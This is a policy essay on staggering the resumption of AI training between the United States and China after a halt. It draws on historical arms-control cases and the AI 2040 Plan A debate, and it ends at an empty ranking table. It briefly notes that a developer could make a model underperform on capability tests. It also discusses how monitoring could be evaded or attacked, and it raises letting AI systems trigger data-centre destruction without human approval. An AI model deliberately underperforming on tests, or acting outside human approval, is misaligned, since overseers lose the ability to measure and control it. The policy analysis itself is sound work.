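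Waiting also puts the second state at a greater disadvantage, because the first state moves further ahead each month. In Gan's game, a state that waits while its rival advances gets a payoff of only 0.6, so the waiting state would do better to join the race at once. Inspections would not deter it, because the penalty for getting caught in Gan's game is that the rival restarts, and here the rival already has. The first state would need other penalties, such as cutting off chips or access to its models.

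The payoff of 0.6 assumes that the waiting state ends up with no control at all. A temporary head start should leave it with some. If x is the share it expects to keep, Gan's formula becomes

payoff for waiting = 0.8 × (1 + 4x) − 0.2 = 0.6 + 3.2x

Waiting then beats a race as long as x is above 12.5%. The threshold is low because the race in this example is costly and carries a 40% chance of catastrophe. A government that thought a second programme would add no danger would value a race at 1.6 and want to keep at least 31%. These figures are not Gan's either and rest on the same invented values.

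A waiting state might therefore tolerate being clearly second, but not if it expected the other state's lead to be decisive. If x is zero, it gains by defecting no matter how good the inspectors are. Its beliefs about the lead matter more at this stage than its chance of getting caught.

The risk of defection also changes over time in a different way. During a mutual halt, the temptation to defect grows as chips accumulate. During the head start, a state with two months left to wait can gain at most two months by restarting early. If progress is steady, the risk should therefore be greatest around the first state's restart and then decline. A sudden acceleration in progress would change this pattern. For example, if the first state automated its research in month eight, the last four months of the wait could matter more than the first eight.

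### Signs that defection is becoming likely

A waiting state's official statements are a poor guide to whether it would defect. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that his country would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon explains that German leaders discounted such warnings because Russia had a reason to make them whether or not it meant to fight, but Russia did fight. Ten years earlier, Japan had concealed how strong its army was, and Russian leaders did not believe it would dare to attack. A waiting state could likewise threaten to defect to get better terms, or stay quiet because it had already begun defecting.

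Actions are more informative, especially those that would make little sense for a state that meant to wait. Most still have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would make it more worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases grow faster than the use of existing AI systems | Preparation for the permitted restart | The restart is still far off, or the chips do not appear at declared sites |
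| Experienced training teams leave their companies together | Layoffs, or better-paid work elsewhere | They join military or intelligence bodies and stop publishing |
| Inspectors face delays or lose access | Protection of trade secrets | The restrictions cover large computing sites that were open before |
| Officials call the first state's restart an "extraordinary event" | Bargaining over other terms | Government lawyers prepare a formal notice of withdrawal |
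| Hackers enter the first state's AI data centres | Ordinary espionage | They seek control of power, cooling or training systems |

An observer should ask how much more likely each sign would be if the state were defecting than if it were complying. If the chance of defection starts at 10%, a sign that is three times as likely under defection raises it to 25%. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 50%. Signs are often related, though. A government that buys extra chips for a lawful restart will probably hire engineers for it too, so the two signs together may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

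Some of the most useful warnings that the waiting state may defect come from the first state's conduct. The waiting state has more reason to defect if the first state's progress suddenly accelerates, if it stops publishing or selling its best models, or if its politicians begin to talk about making the lead permanent. Any suggestion that the agreed restart date might slip would be especially dangerous, because it would confirm the fear behind the commitment problem, that the first state will not honor the agreement.

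False alarms are dangerous for the same reason. Gan assumes that every finding is correct, but real inspectors will sometimes mistake a lawful data centre for a secret training site. If the first state responded by cancelling its rival's restart date, it could drive a compliant rival to defect.

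## How states behaved when arms limits put them second

No well-known arms treaty has let one state resume a forbidden activity before its rival. The closest evidence comes from limits that kept some states behind others: the halt in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In each case we can ask who was behind and by how much, what that state got in return, how it behaved, and whether its rival's lead lasted.

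### The test moratorium of 1958–1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. The halt was voluntary and had no inspectors. Its rules were the same for all three, but the Soviet Union had tested much less than the United States. The Wilson Center's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961) shows the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complaining that his country had carried out less than a third as many explosions as the United States, Britain and France combined. In July 1961, a panel of American scientists under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky advised President John F. Kennedy that the United States would stay ahead for some time if neither country tested, according to the Office of the Historian's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*.

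The Soviet Union voluntarily stopped nuclear testing at the end of March 1958, before the joint halt, while the United States and Britain continued, the National Security Archive notes. The weapons physicist Andrei Sakharov wanted it to wait a full year, because the two Western governments had said a year was all they needed. He also proposed replacing many tests with computer calculations. In a memoir extract reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), he recalls that Khrushchev found the plan unacceptable. Soviet testing resumed that autumn, after about six months. This broke no agreement, but the joint halt was about to begin, and anything Soviet scientists had not tested by then might have had to wait for years.

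#### How the halt ended

By 1961 the Geneva talks were failing, mostly over inspections. The United States and Britain first asked for up to 20 a year in each country and later lowered that to 12, but the Soviet Union would accept only three. Meanwhile France, an American ally that had never joined the halt, had carried out four tests in the Sahara, and a crisis was building over Berlin.

Ogle (1985), who helped run the American tests, describes the pressure on both governments in *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*. In February the American military chiefs urged Kennedy to resume testing if he had no treaty within 60 days. By July more than twice as many Americans supported resuming as opposed it. At the end of that month, Khrushchev told an American envoy that his scientists were pressing him to test but that he had so far held them off. According to the American Institute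 of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, he had already announced the decision to resume at a Kremlin meeting earlier that month, where only Sakharov openly objected.

The Soviet government announced its decision on 30 August, two days before the first test. It said it was an "open secret" that the United States was about to test underground, and complained that French testing put the Soviet Union in an unequal position. The first charge was half true. Kennedy had not decided to test, but American newspapers had reported in July that workers were preparing tunnels at the Nevada test site. The tunnels were a precaution, though Moscow could easily have seen them as a sign that the United States planned to break the halt. They probably did not cause the Soviet decision, because Soviet preparations had been going on for many months.

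In Gan's game, the threat that a rival will restart deters cheating because both states prefer a joint pause to a race. That threat was believable in 1961, since Khrushchev had said a year earlier that any country that broke the moratorium would force others to do the same. He broke it anyway, which suggests that he either preferred a race to a halt that kept him behind or expected the halt to collapse soon whatever he did. The records support both explanations, and a waiting state would find it hard to tell them apart.

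The Soviet Union also chose speed over secrecy. Panofsky's panel could not tell whether the Soviets had been testing underground, and thought three to four years of extensive secret testing could put them ahead. But secret tests had to be small unless the Soviets spent a lot of time and money hiding them. Testing openly in the atmosphere let Soviet scientists try their largest designs within weeks.

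#### How long the American response took

The United States had dismantled most of its testing equipment in Nevada and the Pacific. The laboratories had kept enough experienced staff, and Nevada had eight to ten usable underground sites, built partly for research on detecting earthquakes and explosions. But at the end of August, officials had still not authorised the drilling of new vertical shafts or bought the special cable the instruments needed, because they feared that visible preparations would make the American negotiators look insincere.

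| Date | Event | Days after the first Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 1961 | First Soviet test | 0 |
| 5 September 1961 | Kennedy authorises underground tests | 4 |
| 15 September 1961 | First American underground test | 14 |
| 2 November 1961 | Kennedy announces preparations for atmospheric tests | 62 |
| 2 March 1962 | Kennedy authorises atmospheric tests | 182 |
| 25 April 1962 | First American atmospheric test | 236 |

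The first American test was mainly political. The official in charge told the laboratories that meeting the date mattered more than collecting data, and senior staff at Los Alamos thought the rush was insane. The full response took almost eight months, and the Soviet Union had finished its series long before then. A government that wants to know how quickly it could respond if a rival broke a halt should therefore measure the time to a useful programme, which in this case was 17 times as long as the time to a first test.

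In *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), a speech released by the White House, Kennedy rejected another uninspected halt with the laboratories on standby. He said that top scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never happen, and that his government had found the idea unworkable. An earlier American assessment, in the papers of the Office of the Historian, predicted that the laboratories' decline would depend on how long a halt lasted and whether staff thought it was permanent. A state that is waiting to resume AI training and has a firm restart date should have less trouble keeping its teams together. AI companies would also be better prepared to restart than the bomb laboratories were, because their chips would still be running existing systems.

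#### What each side gained

The Soviet Union carried out 44 tests in just over two months. Kennedy put the yield of the largest at 58 megatons. He was arguing for new American tests and had reason to stress the danger, but he told the public that the series had not given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority. The tests had given Soviet scientists a large amount of data to analyse over the next two or three years.

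A classified review under the physicist Hans Bethe reached a similar conclusion. The Office of the Historian's *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group, January 16* found the Soviet designs highly sophisticated, especially between 1.5 and 5 megatons, but concluded that the Soviet Union would need more tests to match American technology in light warheads. The Soviet Union had narrowed the gap, and it had overtaken the United States in very large bombs, which had limited military use. Eight months without American atmospheric tests had not made the Soviet lead in those bombs decisive.

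Kennedy worried more about future Soviet tests than about those already completed. In his *Letter From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*, he wrote that the existing Western stockpile was large enough, but that the Soviet Union could "test again and again" while the United States held back, and might then make a surprise advance in missile defence. In his March speech, he offered to cancel the American series if the Soviet Union signed an inspected ban before late April. So he was willing to accept one completed Soviet series, but not an open-ended right to more. The Soviet Union did not accept the offer, and it carried out another 66 tests between August and December 1962, according to the Office of the Historian's *Addendum to December 20 Report of NSAM 205 Committee, February 27*.

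Technical need only partly explains the Western response. Panofsky's panel had considered none of the proposed American tests urgent. Moore finds in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* that Britain was very reluctant to resume and did so mainly to support the United States. Governments may answer a rival's restart to look strong or keep an ally happy, even if their experts think it is safe to wait.

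### The naval treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of five countries. It allowed the United States and Britain about 500,000 tons each of battleships and other large warships, and Japan about 300,000 tons, a ratio of 10:10:6. The Japanese navy had wanted seven instead of six. As 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) explains, the Japanese navy calculated that it needed at least 70% of its opponent's strength to win a war in the western Pacific, and the American navy broadly agreed with that estimate.

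The difference between 60% and 70% mattered a great deal to the planners because naval officers of the period commonly assumed that a fleet attacking across an ocean needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. At 70%, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, and at 60% it would be 1.67 times. The treaty therefore moved Japan from just inside the safe range to just outside it. Similarly, a waiting state may not worry much about a few months added to a rival's AI lead until the lead passes a point the waiting state considers dangerous.

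#### Why Japan accepted

In return, Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, obtained Article XIX of the treaty, which banned new fortifications on many Pacific islands, including the American territories of Guam and the Philippines. An attacking American fleet would then have no strong bases near Japan. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that this gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. The United States gave up little, because its secretary of state expected Congress to refuse to fund such bases anyway.

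Without a treaty, Japan would have had to race a much richer country, and Katō saw that a treaty would force the Americans to shrink their own fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Britain had the largest fleet in 1921 but accepted equality with the United States because it feared finishing third if the race went on.

Katō could also silence opponents at home. He was both an admiral and the navy minister, and he overruled the naval officers in his delegation who protested. That authority was personal and ended with his death in 1923.

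#### Why Japan left

The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers and other smaller warships, so the navies began to compete in those. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed most of this gap. It held Japan to about 60% of American tonnage in heavy cruisers, but allowed it about 70% in light cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines. The United States, the stronger power, also agreed to a kind of staggered schedule. It would delay its last three heavy cruisers, which would keep Japan close to 70% in that class until the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

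The 1930 London Naval Treaty did not satisfy the Japanese navy. Officers and opposition politicians accused the government of overriding the naval staff, and in November 1930 an ultranationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the following year. In 1931 the Japanese army seized Manchuria, in northern China, which made a future conflict with the United States more likely and a larger fleet more valuable. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the treaty's limits expired at the end of 1936.

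Japan had therefore remained second for about 14 years, longer than any head start now under discussion. Finke notes that several parties had by then broken the treaty in spirit or outright. Leaving the treaty did not help Japan in the long run. The United States had been slow to build up to its own limits, so for years Japan was closer to it in naval strength than the ratio implied. Once both could build freely, American shipyards far outproduced Japan's during the Second World War. For most of the treaty period, the ratio had protected Japan from a much larger American fleet, although the Japanese officers who opposed the treaty saw the ratio as the cause of their weakness.

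### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty created a much larger inequality. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons, and every other member had to promise never to acquire any. In return, the treaty recognised those members' right to civilian nuclear technology, under inspection. The five also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline. It originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

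Almost all the states that promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons have complied. The treaty has about 190 members, and Finke finds that only North Korea has ever used the withdrawal clause. A few others, including Iraq and Libya, ran secret weapons programmes as members but never finished a bomb. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear-armed have kept their lead over the complying states for more than half a century because the complying states never started building weapons.

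Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up little by promising not to build nuclear weapons. They had no enemy that a bomb would have deterred, and building one would have been expensive and alarmed their neighbours. Some technically capable members, such as West Germany and Japan, faced a nuclear-armed rival but had American protection. South Korea was also protected but began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when it feared that American troops would leave. It gave up the programme under American pressure and ratified the treaty in 1975.

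#### The states that refused or left

India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, China had tested a nuclear bomb two years later, and India had no nuclear-armed ally committed to defending it. Indian governments objected that the treaty permanently allowed some countries to have nuclear weapons while denying them to the rest. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and several weapons in 1998. Pakistan, which had also stayed out of the treaty, tested its own weapons within weeks of the 1998 tests. Israel, the third holdout Finke lists, probably had a bomb before the treaty opened for signature.

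North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1993 it announced its withdrawal, but suspended the decision before the notice period ended. It had by then lost the support of the collapsing Soviet Union and faced a richer South Korea allied with the United States. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003, blaming hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It claimed that it needed to give only one more day of notice, because the rest of the period had passed before the 1993 suspension. It tested its first bomb in 2006. An agreement to halt AI training could prevent a state from shortening its notice this way by requiring a suspended notice period to restart from the beginning.

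Even so, other countries had a long warning under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nearly ten years passed between North Korea's first announcement that it would withdraw and its second, but they could not agree on anything that would both satisfy North Korea and stop its programme. Early warning of defection is of little use to countries that have no response ready.

### What separated acceptance from exit

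| | Test moratorium | Naval treaties | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| State in second place | Soviet Union | Japan | All members except five |
| Size of the disadvantage | Fewer past tests and heavier warheads | 60% of American tonnage in large warships | No nuclear weapons at all |
| What it got in return | An equal halt by its rivals | Limits on Pacific bases, later slower American cruiser building | Civilian technology, a promise of disarmament and, for some, an ally's protection |
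| What it did | Resumed after 34 months, with two days' warning | Stayed for about 14 years, then gave two years' notice | Most complied, a few cheated and one left |
| Whether the rival's lead lasted | It narrowed | It grew once both could build freely | It has lasted over states that complied |

How much the second-place state valued the forbidden weapon explains its behavior much better than how unequal the limits were. Of the three arrangements, the least equal lasted longest, and the only one with equal rules collapsed first. A bomb was worth little to most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty but a great deal to North Korea. That value can also change. A larger fleet became more attractive to Japan as its army expanded into China, so a later government would not tolerate a ratio that an earlier one had willingly signed. With AI, the value could change within months if the first state's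 research suddenly accelerated.

Alliances helped states accept arms limits, but they were neither sufficient nor always necessary. Britain and France built their own bombs despite their alliance with the United States, while many countries with no nuclear-armed ally have complied for decades. An ally's protection is mostly unavailable to the United States and China, the two states most likely to face a staggered resumption, because no third country is strong enough to shield either from the other.

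A state's choice also depended on how it expected to fare in an open race. Katō thought Japan would lose one, so he preferred a poor ratio to no treaty. Khrushchev thought his scientists could compete, and the tests partly proved him right. China has about a seventh of America's AI compute, which puts it closer to Japan's position in 1922. But if its leaders believe that Chinese companies can make up for this with better methods, they will reason more like Khrushchev.

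None of the three arrangements set a date for the second-place state to reach equality. The moratorium had no agreed end, the naval treaties set a date after which Japan could leave but none for equality, and the five nuclear powers have never said when they will disarm. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty complied anyway, so a state that places little value on what is forbidden does not need an end date, though a date may help a great deal when the state values it highly. India objected to permanent inequality, and Kennedy objected to a Soviet right to test indefinitely. A twelve-month wait is easier to accept than either, provided the waiting state believes its rival will honour the date.

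### How far the comparison reaches

Three cases are too few to separate these influences, and almost any explanation can be made to fit them. Japan in the 1930s, for example, had a more valuable use for a large fleet, a more aggressive army and weaker civilian leaders at the same time.

The record also leaves out most of the deals that governments rejected. States sign unequal treaties when they expect to be able to tolerate them, so good compliance among signatories is weak evidence of how a state would behave after accepting a worse deal under pressure. The moratorium is partly free of this problem because it was never a treaty. It lasted less than three years, and reluctance to take the blame for resuming first probably helped it last that long. In June 1961 an American telegram, the Office of the Historian's *Nusup 1257 to Geneva, June 8*, warned that the first country to resume would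 "incur a certain onus". A treaty that permits the first state to restart removes that blame, so fear of blame would restrain only the waiting state.

AI systems might speed up the design of their successors in a way that battleships and bombs did not. The Soviet Union finished its 1961 nuclear test series in about two months, and it still had not gained superiority when American atmospheric tests resumed almost six months later. At ten times the normal pace of AI research, a state that took eight months to respond would fall behind by more than six years of normal progress. Japan also had years to watch American ships being built and could count them in port. A government waiting to resume AI training might have only weeks to notice that its rival had pulled far ahead.

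## Reassurances that keep the lead small

A waiting state has less reason to cheat if the treaty stops its rival from getting far ahead. Drafters could shorten the wait, limit what the first state may do during it, or let both states advance together so that neither waits. All of these options reduce the advantage of the state that would have gone first, and most work only if inspectors can check them.

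### Three months or twelve

The table again covers the case where one state is six months behind when the halt ends, assuming nothing leaks during the head start.

| | Three-month interval | Twelve-month interval |
|---|---|---|
| Leader first, normal pace | Leader 9 months ahead | Leader 18 months ahead |
| Leader first, AI does all the research from day one (moderate acceleration) | Leader about 9 months ahead | Leader about 23 months ahead |
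| Leader first, ten times the normal pace | Leader 3 years ahead | Leader 10.5 years ahead |
| Follower first, normal pace | Leader still 3 months ahead | Follower 6 months ahead |
| What remains of a leader's head start a year later, at the rate in Gan's model | 0.6 months | 2.4 months |

At the normal pace, a three-month head start widens the gap by less than the five-month uncertainty in current measurements of it. A large training run can take three months, so the first state might finish only one new model before its rival restarted. The waiting state would also gain nothing by withdrawing once its rival had restarted, because withdrawal requires four months' notice and the state would be allowed to restart before that notice ran out.

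The first state gives up most of its advantage in return. If the parties made the other state wait because it was not ready to train safely, three months also gives it little time to become ready.

A short interval between restarts fails to keep the lead small if progress is fast enough, since an intelligence explosion that takes two weeks could finish well within three months. It also fails if the first state can extend it. Three extensions of three months each would turn a three-month wait into a twelve-month one, and by then the waiting state would have lost the chance to refuse. The treaty should therefore let the second state restart automatically on the agreed date unless both states choose to delay it.

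### Limits on what the first state may do

A capability ceiling would let the first state train new systems during its head start, but only up to an agreed level. If the ceiling allows c months of normal progress, the earlier formula becomes

lead when the waiting state restarts = g + (the smaller of pH and c) − d

If its progress were capped at three months' worth at the normal pace, a leader that began a twelve-month head start six months ahead would end it nine months ahead, even if it could have moved ten times as fast as normal. It could spend the remaining time on safety work or on getting businesses to use its models. Shortening the head start can't set the same limit, because the leader could still speed up during it.

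A ceiling on model capability would be hard to verify because testers can measure a model only after someone has trained it, and a developer could make the model underperform. The state that resumed training first could also collect better methods without using them, then jump ahead when the ceiling lifted.

Limits on compute are easier to check. The treaty could measure training runs in FLOP, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, and limit the first state to runs no larger than the largest before the halt. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) reports that the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months for a decade, or about fourfold growth a year. Algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year. If each doubling of the combined total produces the same amount of progress, a state with a fixed run size would advance at about 44% of its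 normal pace. A twelve-month head start would then yield a little over five months of normal progress. This protection weakens if AI systems speed up the search for better algorithms, which a limit on run size does not prevent.

Another option is to limit research as a whole. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's Plan A, suggested in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that American companies should spend at most 20% of their compute on research and training, compared with perhaps half today. He guessed that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. Gan's assumption that quadrupling compute doubles research speed implies a 37% slowdown, which would reduce a twelve-month head start to about seven and a half months of progress. Kokotajlo thinks inspectors could enforce the rule without much expertise. But an AI agent doing research uses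 chips in much the same way as one serving a customer, so companies would have a strong incentive to mislabel research as customer use.

A direct limit on AI-assisted research would address the largest danger. Kokotajlo argues that a six-month gap is "not that big of a deal" as long as nobody can use it to start an intelligence explosion. The limit would be hard to draft, though, because AI agents already do much of the routine work in leading laboratories. Inspectors would need to see what the agents were working on, and companies guard that information closely.

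#### An automatic stop

The parties could also agree that the first state must stop training if its lead passes a set limit. How well this works depends on how often inspectors test the first state's models. With monthly tests, a state moving at the normal pace could overshoot the limit by up to one month of progress, while a state moving ten times as fast could overshoot by up to ten months of progress at the normal pace.

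Testers could measure the waiting state's best model once, before the head start began, to leave that state less room to hide progress and trigger the stop early. The first state could still hide its own progress. Honest mistakes are a problem too. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on verification, warns that an agreement will quickly collapse if inspectors treat every technical fault as a deliberate violation, and recommends that both sides agree beforehand on how to investigate an alarm. A sensible stop would therefore begin with a short pause and a second test, without cancelling anyone's restart date.

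### Raising the ceiling together

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, offers a plan that avoids putting either state second. In its scenario, which comes with detailed recommendations, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. The project presents this as the least bad plan it knows of and gives it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

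The scenario begins with a pause of about six months in 2029 while the two countries set up inspections. Companies then resume training under a capability ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they pause again, once their systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Each country regulates its own companies, but everyone can see what the others are doing.

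Under the plan, companies would also publish their training methods and the activity in their research data centres, so that rival companies and foreign governments could spot dangerous work quickly and other developers could catch up. Customers' conversations and the models' files would stay private. The plan also limits economic growth, because a large gap between economies could set off another arms race. If America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years.

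#### Why the authors prefer a tie

Keeping the lead small is mainly meant to stop any government or company from using an intelligence explosion to dominate everyone else, which could happen even if it had solved the technical problem of controlling its AI. Several developers at about the same level could keep one another in check. China might also accept a tie. Kokotajlo expects Chinese leaders to want a deal once they believe that they are losing and that even six months without superintelligence would be dangerous.

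They may not come to believe that. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, points out that China leads in electricity, batteries, robots and many other industries, and may not see an eight-month lag in AI as a reason to open its data centres to inspectors. Kokotajlo replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is plausible, but it means the two governments might want a deal at different times.

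Another complaint in the critique is that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to ban. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. Kokotajlo answered that the authors had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome something better. A staggered resumption has an advantage here because its dates can be fixed in the original agreement, while raising a shared ceiling takes a new agreement each time.

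#### What it costs the United States

In the scenario, America's compute advantage over China shrinks from ten to one before the deal to less than two to one by 2040. American companies also publish the methods that help keep them ahead. Forethought worries that if the deal then collapsed into a race, China would be in a much stronger position to win than it is today.

Kokotajlo considers publication a small concession because he assumes Chinese intelligence already gets most American methods. The loss of relative compute is harder to dismiss. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the terms most attractive to China are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. A staggered resumption creates the same conflict, but the parties can at least bargain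 over how many months apart they resume.

Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should begin by restricting its own companies, then ask China to match the restrictions within weeks. He expects this to shrink the American lead only slightly, because so much Chinese progress builds on American work. It would also give China evidence of American restraint before China had to promise anything.

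### Checking that both sides comply

All these limits depend on knowing where the chips are and what they are doing. Finding large data centres is the easiest part, because they use as much electricity as a city. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips from sales records and visible facilities. Scattered hardware is a poor substitute for large data centres, since the largest training run across separate sites has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

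If the Chinese government doesn't know where the chips smuggled into China are, it can't prove that it isn't hiding them. Kokotajlo therefore wants the US government either to enforce its export controls properly or to repeal them.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, gives a median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. By Gan's rule, the project would do research at about 7% of the speed of one that used all the world's compute, so its own work would produce less than a month of progress in a year. Stolen or published methods could add far more. The author estimates a risk of around 20% that a secret project overtakes the open ones or is on course to do so. That estimate covers about a decade, so the risk during a twelve-month wait should be much smaller.

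#### From switched-off chips to monitored ones

Inspectors could enforce a complete shutdown today by visiting data centres and confirming that the chips are switched off. This would be extremely expensive because the same chips serve paying customers. A cheaper method is to let the chips run existing models while making large-scale training impractical.

Serving users requires sending relatively little data between racks of chips, while training usually requires the racks to exchange very large updates. If engineers limited each rack to 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take more than a day. Training methods that exchange data less often weaken this protection, so inspectors could also record the traffic and rerun a random sample of it to check that the output came from an approved model.

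*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from MIRI, describes a system of this general kind that engineers could add to existing chips using off-the-shelf parts. Confidential data would never leave the building, but guards and inspectors would have to stop anyone from tampering with the equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot the company is building on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

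New chips could also enforce rules themselves, for example by shutting down unless they regularly received a valid code. This would make a compute limit much harder to break, but it would not cover the millions of chips already in use unless someone could modify them.

#### How soon this could work

Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, sets out workable ways to verify some AI agreements but expects serious difficulty with others, such as rules for mobile devices in weapons. Kokotajlo estimates that a crash programme could get monitored data centres running in six to 18 months. He thinks the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Astral Codex Ten gives a similar estimate of one to two years for the monitoring technology.

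Friedman notes that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core parts of this work, including physical inspection and large-scale monitoring, as not started or not on track. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes an early-stage field that lacks people, money and coordination. The shorter estimates assume a level of government effort that does not yet exist, and two years looks optimistic without it.

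#### When openness is itself a danger

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but what they see can also help a rival attack that state. If no level of inspection is both informative and safe enough, the states will keep arming even though both would be better off with a limit. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the great powers' competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

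AI inspections involve the same trade-off. A complete list of data centres is also a list of targets, and published research helps secret projects as well as safety researchers. The *Five counterintuitive insights* post gives rough estimates for three levels of openness:

| Approach | Progress that leaks to secret projects | Safety-relevant information available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Publish almost all methods | 38% | 90% |
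| Let selected, isolated auditors release a filtered account | 24% | 40% |
| Keep methods secret, with only minimal signals from auditors | 7% | 0% |

These are one author's guesses, but they show why more inspection is not always more reassuring. A first state that publishes everything makes it easier for its rival to catch up and to cheat. Kokotajlo hopes for a better compromise, which nobody has built yet, in which one country's AI systems inspect the other's data centres, report only whether they found a violation, and are then erased.

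### Power to disable each other's data centres

Plan A lets both countries keep adding chips, which would make a race much faster if the deal collapsed. It would therefore make the new compute easy to destroy. The United States would build its post-deal data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they received regular codes from the rival country. Both countries would keep some chips in protected "cold storage", in proportions that reflected the balance before the deal.

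The locations are meant to make destruction likely without starting a wider war. If China moved against the Mongolian sites, the Americans could not defend them but could wreck the chips as they left. *Five counterintuitive insights* argues that distant sites would be more dangerous, because the owner might defend them successfully or the rival might decide that destroying them wasn't worth it.

A version of this could help with a staggered resumption. The waiting state would hold a switch for the first state's new data centres, so it could respond if the first state exceeded a ceiling or refused to honour the second restart date. That would make the first state's promises more believable and, provided the threat worked, would be safer than relying on hackers or missiles.

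#### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Forethought doubts that this would work, partly because the rival could detect cheating too slowly. If AI research had become fast enough, a delay of several days might let the cheating state finish an intelligence explosion, or at least copy its models and methods to safety before the rival destroyed its data centres. The cheating state might also have secretly disabled the shutdown codes.

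Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish live logs, so that rivals would notice misbehavior at once. Monthly audits would leave a company a month to misbehave between visits. Live logs help only if they are accurate, and Forethought expects a cheating state to attack the monitoring equipment first, perhaps using millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses.

Forethought is more worried that a government would detect a violation and do nothing. Fear of retaliation would discourage enforcement, as it discourages a nuclear strike, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own in return. To stop the rival from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

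Carrying out the threat would especially hurt the weaker state. By Forethought's figures, China would have about half as much compute as the United States under the deal, but only a tenth as much if both countries fell back on their stored chips. The weaker state, which most needs the threat, would therefore have good reason not to carry it out.

Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge and thinks it should be, so that nobody destroys data centres over a tariff dispute. He also admits that other countries might not act if an American company claimed to have made superintelligence safe and they half believed it. He thinks this would still be better than today's race, because everyone would have had years to study the risks. This is a fair defence of Plan A as a whole, but it implies that the threat works only against dangers that look extreme at the time, so a rival that moved ahead in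 small steps might never provoke it.

Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the threat without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck both economies before anyone checked it.

#### Incentives to strike first

Friedman objects that exposed data centres could make a crisis more dangerous. Unlike protected nuclear forces, data centres in Mongolia could not survive a first strike and be used to retaliate. If either government expected an attack, it might seize, sabotage or destroy the other's sites while it still could.

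The plan's partial reply is that a state that tried to seize the chips would find them destroyed, and both sides would return to roughly the balance they had before the deal, so striking first would win little compute. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that a state whose economy depended less on AI chips could start the destruction deliberately, because its rival would suffer more. Leaders would also have no clear evidence, like a missile on radar, that an attack was justified, and would have to act on the judgement of experts who often disagree.

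Kokotajlo calls Forethought's proposal to freeze chips instead of software "very reasonable", but objects that nobody can undo the discovery of an algorithm. In a staggered resumption, the advantage of freezing chips is that neither state has to trust the other to control a switch.

### Which measures to try first

The ranking below is based on how much each measure would reduce the waiting state's temptation to defect and how soon it could work. The ratings are judgements and assume that governments start preparing now.

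| Rank | Measure | Effect on the temptation to defect | How soon it could work |
|---|---|---|---|
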